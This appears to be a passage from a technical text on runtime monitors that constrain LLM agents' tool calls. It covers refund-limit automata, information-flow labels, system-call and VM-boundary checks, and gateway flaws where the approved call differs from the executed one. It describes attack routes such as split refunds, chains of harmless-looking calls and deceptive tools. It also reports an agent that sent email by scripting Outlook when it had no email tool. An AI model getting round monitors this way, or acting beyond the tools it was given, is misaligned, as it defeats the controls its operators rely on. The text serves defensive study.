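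The researchers tested a version of the monitor that can only block or permit calls, by replaying calls from 12 of the synthetic sessions. It blocked all 12 calls that copied the profile. In another test, it blocked all nine prohibited calls and ran all three authorized ones, which used a customer's occupation. These tests confirm that the code follows its rules, but the researchers acknowledge that they are limited evidence of how the monitor would perform in practice. The calls went to a dummy destination, and the monitor had complete records of where the protected data came from. The monitor would also miss most paraphrases. For example, if the profile gives a customer's age as 43, it would probably not recognize "in her early forties".

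### Ten refunds of 49 euros

Suppose the server correctly enforces the 50-euro limit on each refund, and a malicious ticket leads the agent to request ten refunds of 49 euros. Each request passes that check, but together they total 490 euros. The daily limit is 200 euros, which allows only four of them.

A check that looks at only one call at a time can't enforce the daily limit, because the fifth request may be identical to the first. This rules out IntentFlow, which judges each call separately. It also rules out ordinary Cedar rules, which give the same answer to the same request whatever happened before, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains. To enforce the limit, the monitor has to keep state, meaning a record of earlier calls, and consult it on each new call.

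Attackers can exploit a monitor without memory in subtler ways than repeating a refund. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a set of attacks called STAC, which build a harmful result from a chain of calls that each look harmless. The reported success rate was above 90%.

### A security automaton for the daily limit

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives a precise way to describe a monitor with memory. A security automaton consists of:

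- a countable set Q of states
- a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states
- a countable set I of input symbols, which stand for the steps that the monitored program can take
- a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q, which gives the set of states the automaton can move to from a given state and input

The monitor keeps a set Q′ of the automaton's current states, starting with Q₀. When the program is about to take a step *s*, the monitor computes δ(q, s) for every state *q* in Q′ and combines the results into a new Q′. If the new set is empty, the automaton has no permitted move and the monitor stops the program. Otherwise the program takes the step. Schneider's first example, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, needs only two states, one for before the read and one for after.

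The shop's automaton needs more states because it has to remember a total. To keep it small, suppose that refunds are in whole euros:

Q = {0, 1, 2, …, 200}, the total refunded so far today

Q₀ = {0}

I = {refund(x), midnight, other}, where x is a whole number

δ(q, refund(x)) = {q + x} if 1 ≤ x ≤ 50 and q + x ≤ 200, and ∅ otherwise

δ(q, midnight) = {0}

δ(q, other) = {q}

The symbol "other" stands for calls that this rule doesn't concern, such as read_order. The requests for 49 euros then go as follows:

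| Request | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 49 | Allow |
| 2 | 49 | 98 | Allow |
| 3 | 98 | 147 | Allow |
| 4 | 147 | 196 | Allow |
| 5 | 196 | 245 | Refuse |

The automaton enforces both refund limits. The condition 1 ≤ x is needed because a "refund" of minus 49 euros would otherwise lower the total and allow another payment.

In Schneider's basic design, the monitor ends the program at the first violation. The shop would prefer to refuse the fifth refund, leave the total at 196, and let the agent continue with other work. Schneider concludes that letting monitors notify the program of a violation would not change which policies they can enforce.

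The shop's total never exceeds 200, so storing a single small number is enough. Some policies need a record that grows without limit, such as Schneider's example of a rule that compares a value with the sum of all its earlier values.

### What the monitor should count

The automaton receives one call at a time, but agents often send several at once. AWS's Dogwood extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls, and InfoQ describes a problem that AWS demonstrated with Dogwood. Suppose a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 but counts only finished transfers. If three requests for $2,000 each arrive together, none has finished when the monitor checks the others, so it allows all three. If the policy counts requests instead, it denies the third.

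If a limit counts requests, refused requests can use it up. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a cap on transfers that counts every attempt, including denied and failed ones, which AWS considers the safer reading of such a rule. If the shop counted refunds this way, one refused request for 5,000 euros would use up the day's allowance, and a malicious ticket could block everybody else's refunds. A better method is to add the amount to the total when the server approves a refund and subtract it if the payment fails. The server must check the limit and add the amount in one indivisible step, so that two simultaneous requests can't both use the same remaining allowance.

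The monitor also has to count refunds over the right period. If the total resets at midnight, the agent could refund 200 euros at 23:58 and another 200 at 00:02. A sliding window, which counts all refunds in the past 24 hours, would prevent this, but the monitor would then need to keep the time and amount of each refund as well as the total. Dogwood uses sliding windows, and AWS notes that a rule that resets on a calendar boundary needs a different control.

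The monitor should also add up refunds across sessions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the gateway applies such rules within a session, and the caller supplies the session's ID, so a new session starts a new count. If the shop's harness opened a session for each ticket, the agent could refund 49 euros on each of ten tickets, and the monitor would never record a total above 49. AWS says its gateway can't enforce a daily cap across a customer's concurrent sessions. The shop should therefore store the total under the agent's authenticated identity, where the agent can't reset it. The total must also include refunds made through nested calls, such as those from run_steps.

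### Policies that depend on what the agent has learned

A monitor may need to store the results of earlier calls as well as the amounts. Tiffany and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. If the only restriction were a list of permitted tool names, the agent could send any amount to anyone. Limits fixed in advance don't solve this, because the right recipient and amount are unknown until the agent reads the transaction history.

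Before the agent starts, Sapien has a language model write a policy for the task. The model reads the user's request and the tool documentation, but no outside data that an attacker might control. For the refund, the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow it to send money only to a sender and in an amount that appeared in the past week's transactions. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton much like Schneider's, except that it also stores the results of earlier calls.

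Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a list of tool names that a language model selected for each task. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. AgentDojo is a benchmark of short tasks in settings such as banking and travel, and Toolathlon has longer tasks across 32 applications.

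| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by the list of names | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83% to 87% | 93% to 95% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

This is the most direct test of premise 3, since it measures how much an attacker can do with permitted tools alone. The list did much worse on Toolathlon because the researchers designed those attacks around tools the user's task needed. AgentDojo's attacks often require a tool the task doesn't need, and a list can block those by omitting the tool. The shop's attackers would presumably behave more like those in the Toolathlon test, because they can find out which tools a support agent has and use them.

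The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from memory, because Sapien also checks arguments and the list has neither feature. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks Sapien missed depended on the meaning of text, such as the contents of a message, which its fixed rules couldn't judge.

### Policies that no monitor can enforce

Schneider also proved a limit on what monitors can do. In his terms, an execution is the sequence of steps that a program takes on one run, and a policy accepts or rejects a whole set of possible executions. A monitor watches one execution as it happens, and stops the program if necessary. Write Π for a set of executions, σ for a single execution, and P̂ for the test that the monitor applies to one execution. The monitor can enforce a policy P only if three conditions hold:

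- P must judge each execution separately, because the monitor sees only one: P(Π) ⇔ P̂(σ) holds for every σ in Π.
- If a partial execution τ fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too, because the monitor can't wait to find out whether things improve: ¬P̂(τ) ⇒ ¬P̂(τσ) for every σ.
- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, because the monitor can't wait for ever: ¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ¬P̂(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ.

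A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. It requires that some bad thing never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite step. Schneider proved that no monitor of this type can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property.

The daily limit is a safety property, because the violation happens at the refund that takes the total above 200. A rule that every customer owed a refund must eventually receive it is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen. The monitor can't detect a violation of this rule at any step, because however long a customer has waited, the refund might still come. Sapien has the same limitation. If a prompt injection makes the agent stop working, there is no forbidden call for Sapien to block.

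The shop could also require the refund within two days. That rule is a safety property, since a violation occurs when the two days run out. But a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't stop the clock. Schneider uses a similar example to show that being a safety property is necessary but not sufficient for a rule to be enforceable by such a monitor. The midnight step in the shop's automaton doesn't cause this problem, because the automaton always has a permitted move when midnight arrives. A server that issued overdue refunds itself could meet the deadline, but Schneider's theorem doesn't cover monitors that act on the program's behalf.

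### Why information flow is different

Suppose the shop has a rule that nothing about Alice's order may reach Bob. The support agent reads Alice's order and later tells Bob that his parcel will arrive on Tuesday. The message reveals something about Alice if it would have been different had her order been different. Checking this requires comparing at least two executions, one of which never happened. An execution monitor can only enforce policies that judge each execution separately, and information flow policies don't, so Schneider concludes that no execution monitor can enforce this policy exactly.

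Dong and colleagues tested whether two models would use a customer's income in their tool calls after being told not to. They gave the models customer profiles that differed only in income and compared the resulting calls. The calls differed in all 20 matched sets, but calls with the same income differed just as often, mostly in wording, and the product category in the offer never changed. The researchers found no evidence that income had influenced the calls. They needed 60 calls to reach that conclusion, whereas a monitor has to decide about one call before it runs.

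A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property and implies the one the shop wants. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file is an example. It keeps the file's contents out of later messages, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. In the shop, a rule against sending email after reading an order would make the support agent useless.

### Labels that follow the data

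Provenance tracking gives a closer approximation. The monitor labels each piece of data and passes the label on whenever the data moves. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for agents that run programs on a computer. In its example, a company lets an agent upload a status report to an outside website but wants to keep its inventory private. Tether labels the inventory as sensitive and the report as public, and allows the upload. If the agent then copies the inventory into the report, the report becomes sensitive too, and Tether refuses an identical upload. A single rule is enough however many intermediate copies the agent makes, because the label follows the data through each one.

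The shop could use the set of customers whose data may have contributed to a piece of text as its label. Let L be the label of everything the model has read so far. When the model reads a record *r*, and when it tries to email a customer *c*, the monitor applies two rules:

read r: L becomes L ∪ label(r)

email c: allow only if L ⊆ {c}

The agent reads Alice's order, so L is {Alice} and the agent may email her. It then reads Bob's order, and L becomes {Alice, Bob}. The monitor now blocks every email to Bob, even one that mentions only his parcel, because it can't determine which parts of the model's input influenced the message. The simplest fix is to start each ticket with an empty context and L = ∅. Small leaks could remain, since Bob might infer from a refused refund that other customers have already used up the day's allowance.

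Dong and colleagues' monitor looks for exact matches to protected values in the arguments, so it allows a harmless email after the agent has read private data but can miss a paraphrase of that data. Labels catch the paraphrase but may block the harmless email. Tether accepts such unnecessary blocks by design. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, whatever the script actually wrote.

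In Sistla and colleagues' tests with coding agents, Tether flagged 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another, and it blocked every attack that the researchers counted as within its scope. That scope excludes attacks that violate no rule about data flow, as well as runs that involve state Tether can't trace in detail, such as the contents of a database, although Tether can block access to such state altogether. False alarms might be more frequent for a support agent, because most of its data passes through the model's context, while a coding agent can copy a file without the model reading it.

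Labels must also stay with the data when one agent hands work to another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, whose rules can follow a chain of events across several agents. If the support agent reads Alice's order and gives a summary to a helper agent, such a rule can still stop the helper from sending the summary to Bob. This works only if the record of where data came from is complete and nobody can falsify it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats this as a prerequisite for any rule that depends on history. If the helper can copy Alice's order from a shared disk that the monitor doesn't watch, the data arrives without a label and the rule doesn't stop the email to Bob.

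## Actions that never pass through the tool interface

A helper agent can copy Alice's order from a shared disk without any call to read_order. Premise 4 assumes this can't happen, because it says that every effect passes through listed tools. The premise usually fails for an agent that can run its own programs.

### An agent with no email tool

*Your Agent Has a Side Door* (Greenberg, 2026) recounts a story that Michael Forrester of the consultancy Accenture told at the MCP Dev Summit in Toronto in October 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). An employee wanted an agent to send email. The company had not given the agent an email tool, but the agent wrote a script and sent the mail through the Outlook desktop app, using the employee's own access.

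Forrester did not regard this as a security violation, because the agent used capabilities that were already on an approved machine. The outcome was acceptable if the company simply hadn't got round to adding an email tool. But if it had left the tool out because it didn't want agents to send email, the agent violated that policy without breaking any access control. The anecdote is second-hand and doesn't show how often this happens, but it required no attacker, since the agent was trying to do what its user had asked.

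Greenberg recommends starting from an action, such as sending email, and listing every way the agent could perform it. Apart from the email tool, the usual routes are:

- A shell, which runs commands. A script can operate a mail program on the same machine.
- A browser in which the user is already signed in to webmail.
- A credential in the agent's environment, such as an access token that allows its holder to send mail.
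- Code that the agent writes, which can contact a service directly, or run later when somebody else uses the project.

Greenberg would also record whose identity each route uses to reach the mail service. The email tool might use an account with narrow rights, but the shell and the browser act as the employee, with all the employee's rights. The unchecked routes can therefore give the agent more authority than the checked one.

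### Why checking tool calls does not help

Call-time checks on tools depend on premise 4 as much as filtering does. Even a strict rule for an email tool would not have stopped the Outlook script, because the script never called such a tool.

Because the shell is itself a tool, the harness does receive a call when the agent runs its script, and on this view premise 4 survives. But premise 3 then fails badly, because whether the shop should permit the call depends on what the program will do. As Tiffany and colleagues pointed out about tools that run Python code, no simple comparison of arguments can settle that. The call may not even include the program's text, only the name of a file to run.

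*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) shows how much a check on tool calls can miss. Joos and Pradel gave a coding agent real programming tasks combined with 340 attacks. The attacks covered 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data and overwriting credentials, each delivered in four ways. One defence they tested, Drift, uses a language model to check each tool call against a plan based on the user's request. Their own system, AgentBouncer, checks the operations that programs request from the operating system. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

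| How the attack reached the agent | No defence | Drift | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction added to the task | 98% | 34% | 13% |
| A tool that secretly does more than it advertises | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| A harmful script already on the machine, which the task says to run | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Harmful code in the project, which runs with its tests | 100% | 100% | 7% |

Drift stopped many attacks whose harmful command appeared in the call, but none of the attacks in the other three rows, where the call looked like ordinary work. The comparison is a little unfair to Drift, since its designers built it for a small set of predefined tools and Joos and Pradel had to adapt it to a shell. Even so, checking the same calls more accurately would not reveal what a deceptive tool does after it starts.

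A check can stop most hidden attacks simply because it blocks most tool calls. When the researchers used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge each tool call, only 11% of attacks succeeded. But it also refused 72% of legitimate tool calls when there was no attack, and the agent completed about 1% of its tasks.

### Complete relative to an interface

Let E be the set of all effects that an agent can have on the objects a policy protects, by any route. Let M(i) be the set of effects that pass through an interface *i*, such as the tool interface. A monitor at *i* can provide complete mediation only if

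E ⊆ M(i)

If the condition fails, some effects are in E but not in M(i), and they occur whatever rule the monitor applies.

Whether the condition holds also depends on what the policy protects. A server that checks every tool call satisfies the condition if the shop wants to protect only the use of its tools, but if the shop wants to protect customer records, the condition fails when an agent has the database password. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes complete mediation, for defences at the tool interface, as "an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the mechanism".

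A developer can satisfy the condition by removing routes, which makes E smaller, or by choosing an interface with a larger M(i). The shop's support agent can do its job without a shell, a browser or a stored password, so the shop should remove them. A coding agent has to run programs to be useful, so its developer has to put a check where those programs can't avoid it instead.

### Four places for a check

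To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program has to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. A developer can check these calls below the tool interface. They can also check traffic where it leaves the machine, or leave the decision to the service that controls the resource.

| Where the check happens | Information available there | What it misses |
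|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments, and the user's request if the harness supplies it | Effects of scripts, browsers and the tool's own code |
| System call | Each file, program and network connection that the supervised programs ask for | The purpose of the request, the contents of encrypted traffic, and actions by unsupervised programs |
| Network boundary | Destinations, and the contents of requests if a proxy decrypts them | Changes that stay on the machine, and often what a request means to the service that receives it |
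| Service that owns the resource | Every request for that service's own records, the account behind it, and the records' current state | Other services, and the difference between a person and an agent that share an account |

The Toronto email would probably have been difficult to stop at most of these points. A check on system calls could detect the script contacting Outlook, but Outlook would then connect to the mail server, and a monitor that supervised only the agent's programs would not cover that connection. At the network boundary, the connection would look like any other from the employee's mail program. The mail service could refuse the message, but the sender would appear to be the employee.

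Greenberg nevertheless favours putting the decision in the mail service, because a gateway can't stop traffic that never goes through it. The advice is sound if the agent has its own account with fewer rights. If the agent can use the employee's account, any rule strict enough to stop the agent will also stop the employee. In the shop, the database could refuse every deletion requested through the support agent's account. This would block the agent's deletions whatever route it took, as long as it couldn't obtain a manager's password.

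A service also protects only its own records. The shop's database can block the agent from deleting Alice's order, but it can't control where the agent sends the order after reading it.

### AgentBouncer and system calls

In one of Joos and Pradel's attacks, a tool correctly checks that a patch (a file of proposed code changes) is well formed, but also secretly deletes a system file that holds user-group passwords. The tool call and its result look harmless. AgentBouncer intercepts the deletion request before the operating system carries it out and refuses only that request, and the agent still finishes its task.

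AgentBouncer represents each request as an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then goes through four steps, and stops as soon as one of them gives a decision:

1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the current run.
2. It consults a fixed profile. The default profile has 60 entries, all of which allow common requests such as running standard system programs.
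3. It checks whether an earlier approval covers the whole directory or group of web addresses that contains the resource.
4. It asks a language model, called the arbiter, whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The arbiter refuses anything unsafe. If it is unclear whether the request is necessary, the arbiter has to be more certain that it is safe.

A system call to open a network connection contains only an IP address and a port, so installing a package and sending out stolen data can look the same. AgentBouncer therefore forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, and it applies the same four steps to each request.

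With AgentBouncer, 36 of the 340 attacks (10.6%) succeeded, compared with 99.4% without a defence. Without an attack, the agent solved 73% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71% without it. AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one request in 3.4% of legitimate tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result, because many programs keep running when denied a file they can do without.

The researchers also tested AgentSentinel, which monitors events on the machine and kills a program after it does something suspicious. A third of the attacks succeeded against it. In 24 cases it killed the program only after the attack had taken full effect. Even a monitor at a low layer has to check an action before it happens.

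### Remembered decisions again

A task without an attack involved 28,167 decisions on average. The fixed profile handled 96.7% of them and remembered decisions covered another 3.3%, which left about eight for the arbiter. Joos and Pradel estimate that if the arbiter had decided every request, one task would have taken it 25.5 hours and cost about $13. With the profile and remembered decisions, the arbiter took 25 seconds and cost less than half a cent. AgentBouncer as a whole increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds, which is tolerable for a coding agent that works alone but would be annoying in a conversation.

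These savings come from remembering earlier permission decisions, a practice that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. If an attacker changed a script after AgentBouncer had given a program permission to run it, AgentBouncer would let the changed script start. The damage is limited because the script still needs permission for new requests, such as deleting a file. AgentBouncer also discards its remembered decisions at the end of each run.

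Approvals that cover a whole directory are riskier than approvals for a single file. In one test, the arbiter allowed a program to read a harmless file of system information and extended the approval to everything in the same part of the file system. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without a new decision. That setting only gave the size of a block of reserved memory, and remembered decisions accounted for just two of the 36 successful attacks. But the same mistake could expose secrets on a machine that stores them next to harmless files.

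Most of the other successful attacks were single steps that were not clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Some of the more serious failures happened because the arbiter lacked information. Five of 20 attempts to plant harmful code in a file that runs when the user opens a shell succeeded, because the arbiter had information on which file the program was trying to change but not on what it would write there.

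The results come from one coding agent and a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapted to AgentBouncer might succeed more often. But the difference between AgentBouncer and Drift is too large to be an accident of the dataset, at least for harmful actions that happen inside a tool.

### Kairos and effects that can wait

Hempel and colleagues' Kairos system runs the whole agent inside a small virtual machine. The agent can affect the outside world only by changing files in its working directory, sending network requests, or writing to its user's terminal. A monitor on the host machine handles the file changes and network requests. It receives the same kind of event whether a tool or a script made the change or request, and it doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

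The monitor can release an effect, refuse it, or defer the decision. Its policy works as follows:

1. If the operator has written a rule that forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. The monitor releases the effect if the values that direct it, such as a recipient or a web address, came from a trusted source, and its destination may receive the data it carries.
3. Otherwise, the monitor defers the effect. A separate language model, called the oracle, later releases or refuses it.

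Kairos applies a file change to the agent's private copy of the directory while the change awaits a decision. It can also hold back an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as it does when fetching a web page, the oracle has to decide at once.

Hempel and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that follows an online guide to setting up a project. One step installs a hook, a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Many honest guides include the same step, so the monitor can't determine whether this guide is malicious. Kairos defers the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle uses the attempt as evidence that the hook is malicious and discards the hook.

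Schneider derived his limits on monitors by assuming that a monitor could not wait to find out whether a suspicious execution would turn out well. Kairos can wait, as long as nothing irreversible has left the virtual machine. This lets it enforce some policies that a monitor can't enforce if it can only allow or stop execution.

If the virtual machine has no other exits, even an entirely hostile agent can affect the outside world only through the monitor. Kairos makes one exception, for traffic to a provider that hosts the agent's model. The monitor records this traffic but always releases it, so the operator has to trust the provider with whatever the agent sends.

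The researchers tested Kairos on three collections of simulated tasks, including AgentDyn and AutoDojo. In AgentDyn, the agent can't know all the necessary steps in advance. In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each injected instruction over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With Kairos | Harmless tasks completed without a defence | With Kairos |
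|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

These results are weaker evidence for the boundary than they appear. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so there were no real files or network requests for Kairos to intercept. Instead, the researchers wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event, and the policy specified which tools were reversible and which argument held the destination. The scores therefore measure how well Kairos decides when it has information from the tool interface, which a monitor at the real boundary would lack. The researchers measured only speed at the real boundary, so the tests don't show how many attacks Kairos would stop there. Checking added about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 millisecond per network request,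 which is negligible beside the time a model takes to respond.

Deferral also makes tasks harder to complete when the agent needs the result of a held action. During attacks on AgentDyn, the agent completed 37% of its users' tasks with Kairos, compared with 56% without a defence. Most of the drop came from tasks in which the agent had to continue past two or more held effects.

### Sandboxes inside the tool

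A third design puts the checks inside the tool's own code. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026) argue that system calls are too general for most policies. The same "write" call can change a file, send data over a network or pass a message to another program. They prefer to check the library functions that programmers normally use, such as one that writes a file, because these are easier to refer to in a policy.

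Their system first analyses a tool's code without running it and lists every kind of effect the tool might have. In their example, a file-writing tool also reports its use to an outside server, which its description doesn't mention. The analysis would reveal the network connection, and a policy for confidential projects could then reject the tool.

The analysis can't determine which file the tool will write, since that depends on the arguments of a later call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox, a piece of code that compares the actual file or destination with a policy for the current call. The analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every effect and hasn't altered the policy before it reaches the sandboxes.

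Adam and colleagues compared four arrangements in three scenarios, each with a version the user wanted and one the user didn't. In one scenario, the agent copies a configuration file into a project and later publishes the project. This is fine unless the file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed, of 3 | Unwanted versions blocked, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 | 1 |
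| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox around each effect | 3 | 3 |

The perfect score in the last row means little by itself, because there were only three scenarios and the researchers assumed that a correct policy was available for each call. The failures of the fixed sandbox are more informative, because they show that no single fixed rule about network access works in both cases. The sandbox let the agent publish the secret key, but blocking network access altogether would have stopped the harmless project too.

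The design also requires a lot of work from developers, who have to rewrite their tools. The prototype analyses only tools written in the programming language Rust, and it can't follow what happens inside shell commands, databases or online services. It runs shell commands in a temporary copy of the file system and limits which web domains they can reach, but that limit can't distinguish reading a social media post from publishing one. If a tool runs on somebody else's server, the user needs proof that the server is running the analysed code. With that proof, this approach might detect that the shop's email company had begun keeping copies of messages.

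### What the lower layers do not know

A check at a lower layer covers more routes but has less information about what the user wanted. When the support agent refunds 30 euros for the broken mug, a check on the tool call can use the amount, the order number and the open ticket. A check at the system-call layer can detect only that a program is trying to connect to the payment provider. A proxy that decrypts the request could recover the amount, but probably not the ticket or the customer's complaint. Hempel and colleagues call this loss of information a semantic gap.

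Whether to allow a system call can depend on the agent's task. Joos and Pradel give the example of an agent that tries to add a line to the user's shell settings. The edit is necessary if the user asked the agent to change where the shell looks for programs, but suspicious if the user asked it to update a project's documentation.

Both groups tested their systems without a component that considers the task. Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and refused everything outside the fixed profile. None of the 340 attacks succeeded, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 73% to 8%. Hempel and colleagues refused every effect that Kairos would have deferred. Attack success on AgentDojo hardly changed, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 85% to 43%.

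AgentBouncer and Kairos recovered the lost work by passing information down from the higher layer. AgentBouncer's arbiter reads the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation for it. Kairos's oracle reads the task and a record of the agent's earlier effects. The system call or the virtual machine's boundary determines which actions the monitor can stop, and the information from the higher layer helps it decide whether to stop them.

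It makes sense for the shop to enforce its rules in several places. The server should enforce the refund limits when a refund_order call arrives, because it has both the amount and the agent's running total. The support agent's database account should not have permission to delete customers. If the shop later uses a coding agent to maintain its website, that agent should work inside a virtual machine with no customer data and no signed-in mail program, because a rule about tool names would do little to restrict what its scripts can do.

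## How the check itself can fail

Even if the shop's server checks every call when it arrives, and the support agent has no other route to the shop's data, the code that makes the check can still be wrong. Anderson required a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to verify. Several flaws published in 2026 were in software that had a sensible check but didn't meet these requirements.

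### Tools that left out the check

Grackle is an open-source system in which agents work on separate tasks. It is supposed to confine each agent to its own part of the work, and each tool in its MCP server has to check that the agent calling it stays within that part. According to GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026), several tools that change data lacked this check, although similar tools had it. An agent that followed a malicious instruction could therefore interfere with other tasks and sessions.

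Grackle's backend did not catch these calls. The MCP server connected to it with a full-access key no matter which agent made the request, and the backend did not identify the agent. A tool without its own check therefore had no protection.

Testing might easily miss this flaw. In Grackle, a developer who tested one of the correct tools would have concluded that the check worked. In the Kubernetes server, by contrast, no tool had a check on the call, so a test of any hidden tool would have revealed the problem. The risk grows with the number of tools. Suppose the shop has 40 tools and its developers remember to add the check 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 40 tools have it is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

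The better design puts the check in one function that runs before any tool's code and refuses calls to any tool that has no rule. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of default in 1975 because mistakes under it tend to block something legitimate, which somebody notices. If a developer at the shop adds a tool and forgets its rule, the tool doesn't work until the developer writes one.

To keep an agent within its own task, a shared function needs the name of the argument that identifies the task, which may differ between tools. The developer can declare this once for each tool, and the function can refuse calls to any tool without a declaration. Grackle's backend should also check which agent is responsible for a request. On 12 July 2026, ten days after publishing the advisory, GitLab still listed no fixed version.

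A central check also fails if some requests bypass it. In Kuadrant's MCP gateway, an internal path skipped the component that enforces permissions, according to GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026). Kuadrant's *MCP Gateway 0.7 Release* reports a critical security fix for that path.

Software can collect the information a check needs and then not use it. Envoy AI Gateway, another open-source gateway, put the caller's identity into each session ID so that nobody else could take over the session. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Envoyproxy/Ai-Gateway package* reports that the code for resuming a session never compared that identity with the current caller's. Anyone who obtained a session ID could resume the session and act in it.

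### Approving one tool and running another

A check can run on every call and still fail if it examines something different from what the server executes. Envoy AI Gateway had a flaw of this kind. An MCP message consists of named fields, and the message standard requires software to match those names exactly. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) explains that the gateway matched them more loosely. A strict component could therefore read a message as a call to one tool while the gateway read it as a call to another.

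The gateway then rewrote the message to match how it had parsed it and passed it on, so the tool server received an ordinary, valid call. In the shop, a proxy in front of the gateway might approve a call to read_order, and the gateway might then send the server a call to delete_customer. The proxy's log would record only the approved call to read_order.

To state the requirement exactly, let *m* be the message, C(m) the call that the checking component reads in it, and E(m) the call that the tool server finally executes. The check protects the server only if

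C(m) = E(m)

for every message that the check approves. Otherwise the policy can permit C(m) and forbid E(m), and the forbidden call runs. This resembles the gap between check and use, except that the caller's permission stays the same and the call changes.

GitLab gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.7. The flaw matters only if a component in front of the gateway makes the authorization decision, but then it could defeat that decision completely. GCVE's *GHSA-4GPH-2HHR-5MWG* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, describes the gateway as a confused deputy because it turns a request that other components trusted into a different one. The entry also traces part of the fault to MCP's library for the Go programming language, so other programs that use the library may have been affected.

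Version 0.6.0 fixed the flaw. The entry recommends matching field names exactly, rejecting unknown fields in the parts of the message that the protocol reserves, and not rewriting messages without a reason. But a gateway often has a good reason to rewrite a call. If it combines several tool servers, it may add a prefix to each tool's name so that two servers can both offer a tool called search, and it must remove the prefix before forwarding the call. It is therefore safer to check the call after the last rewrite. The gateway can check the same parsed call that it will send, and the tool server can check the call that it is about to run.

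The two readings can also differ on which server a call is for. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a flaw in Agentgateway that affected configurations with sessions and several groups of tool servers. A request could resume a session from a different group than the one the gateway had selected for that request. Version 1.4.0 stores the group's name with the session, compares it with the group selected for the current request, and rejects a mismatch. The flaw scored 8.1 for severity, much higher than Envoy's message flaw.

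### A tool's name in two places

MCP's July 2026 version gives two components another way to read a call differently. A gateway can now read the tool's name from a header, but the name also appears in the message body, which the tool server needs to run the call.

The protocol's designers anticipated that the two copies might disagree. The list of changes from Model Context Protocol includes an error called HeaderMismatch, which now has a formal definition in the protocol's schema as well as a description in the text. The error gives a server a standard way to refuse such a request, but the protection depends on what the server actually does. Suppose the shop's gateway checks only the header, and a request arrives with read_order in the header and delete_customer in the body:

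| What the tool server does | Result |
|---|---|
| Compares the header with the body | It refuses the request because the names differ |
| Ignores the header and runs the tool named in the body | It deletes the customer, although the gateway approved only read_order |
| Checks the agent's permission to use the tool named in the body | It refuses the request because the agent may not delete customers |

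The second row is a realistic risk during the move to the new version, because a server written for an older version probably won't check these headers. A gateway in front of such a server has to compare the two names itself, so it must read the body, which the header was meant to make unnecessary.

The same applies to any argument copied into a header, such as the refund amount. If the gateway reads 30 euros in the header and the server pays the 5,000 in the body, the limit of 50 has no effect. A gateway that renames tools must change the name in both the header and the body, or the server will reject legitimate calls.

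### A gateway that accepted invalid keys

Red Hat (2025) introduced Kuadrant's gateway as a way to put many tool servers behind one address, and asked how to control which users can reach which tools across them. With a gateway, the administrator can write those rules in one place. But a gateway usually needs credentials for the systems behind it, so an attacker who gets past its check may be able to use all of those systems.

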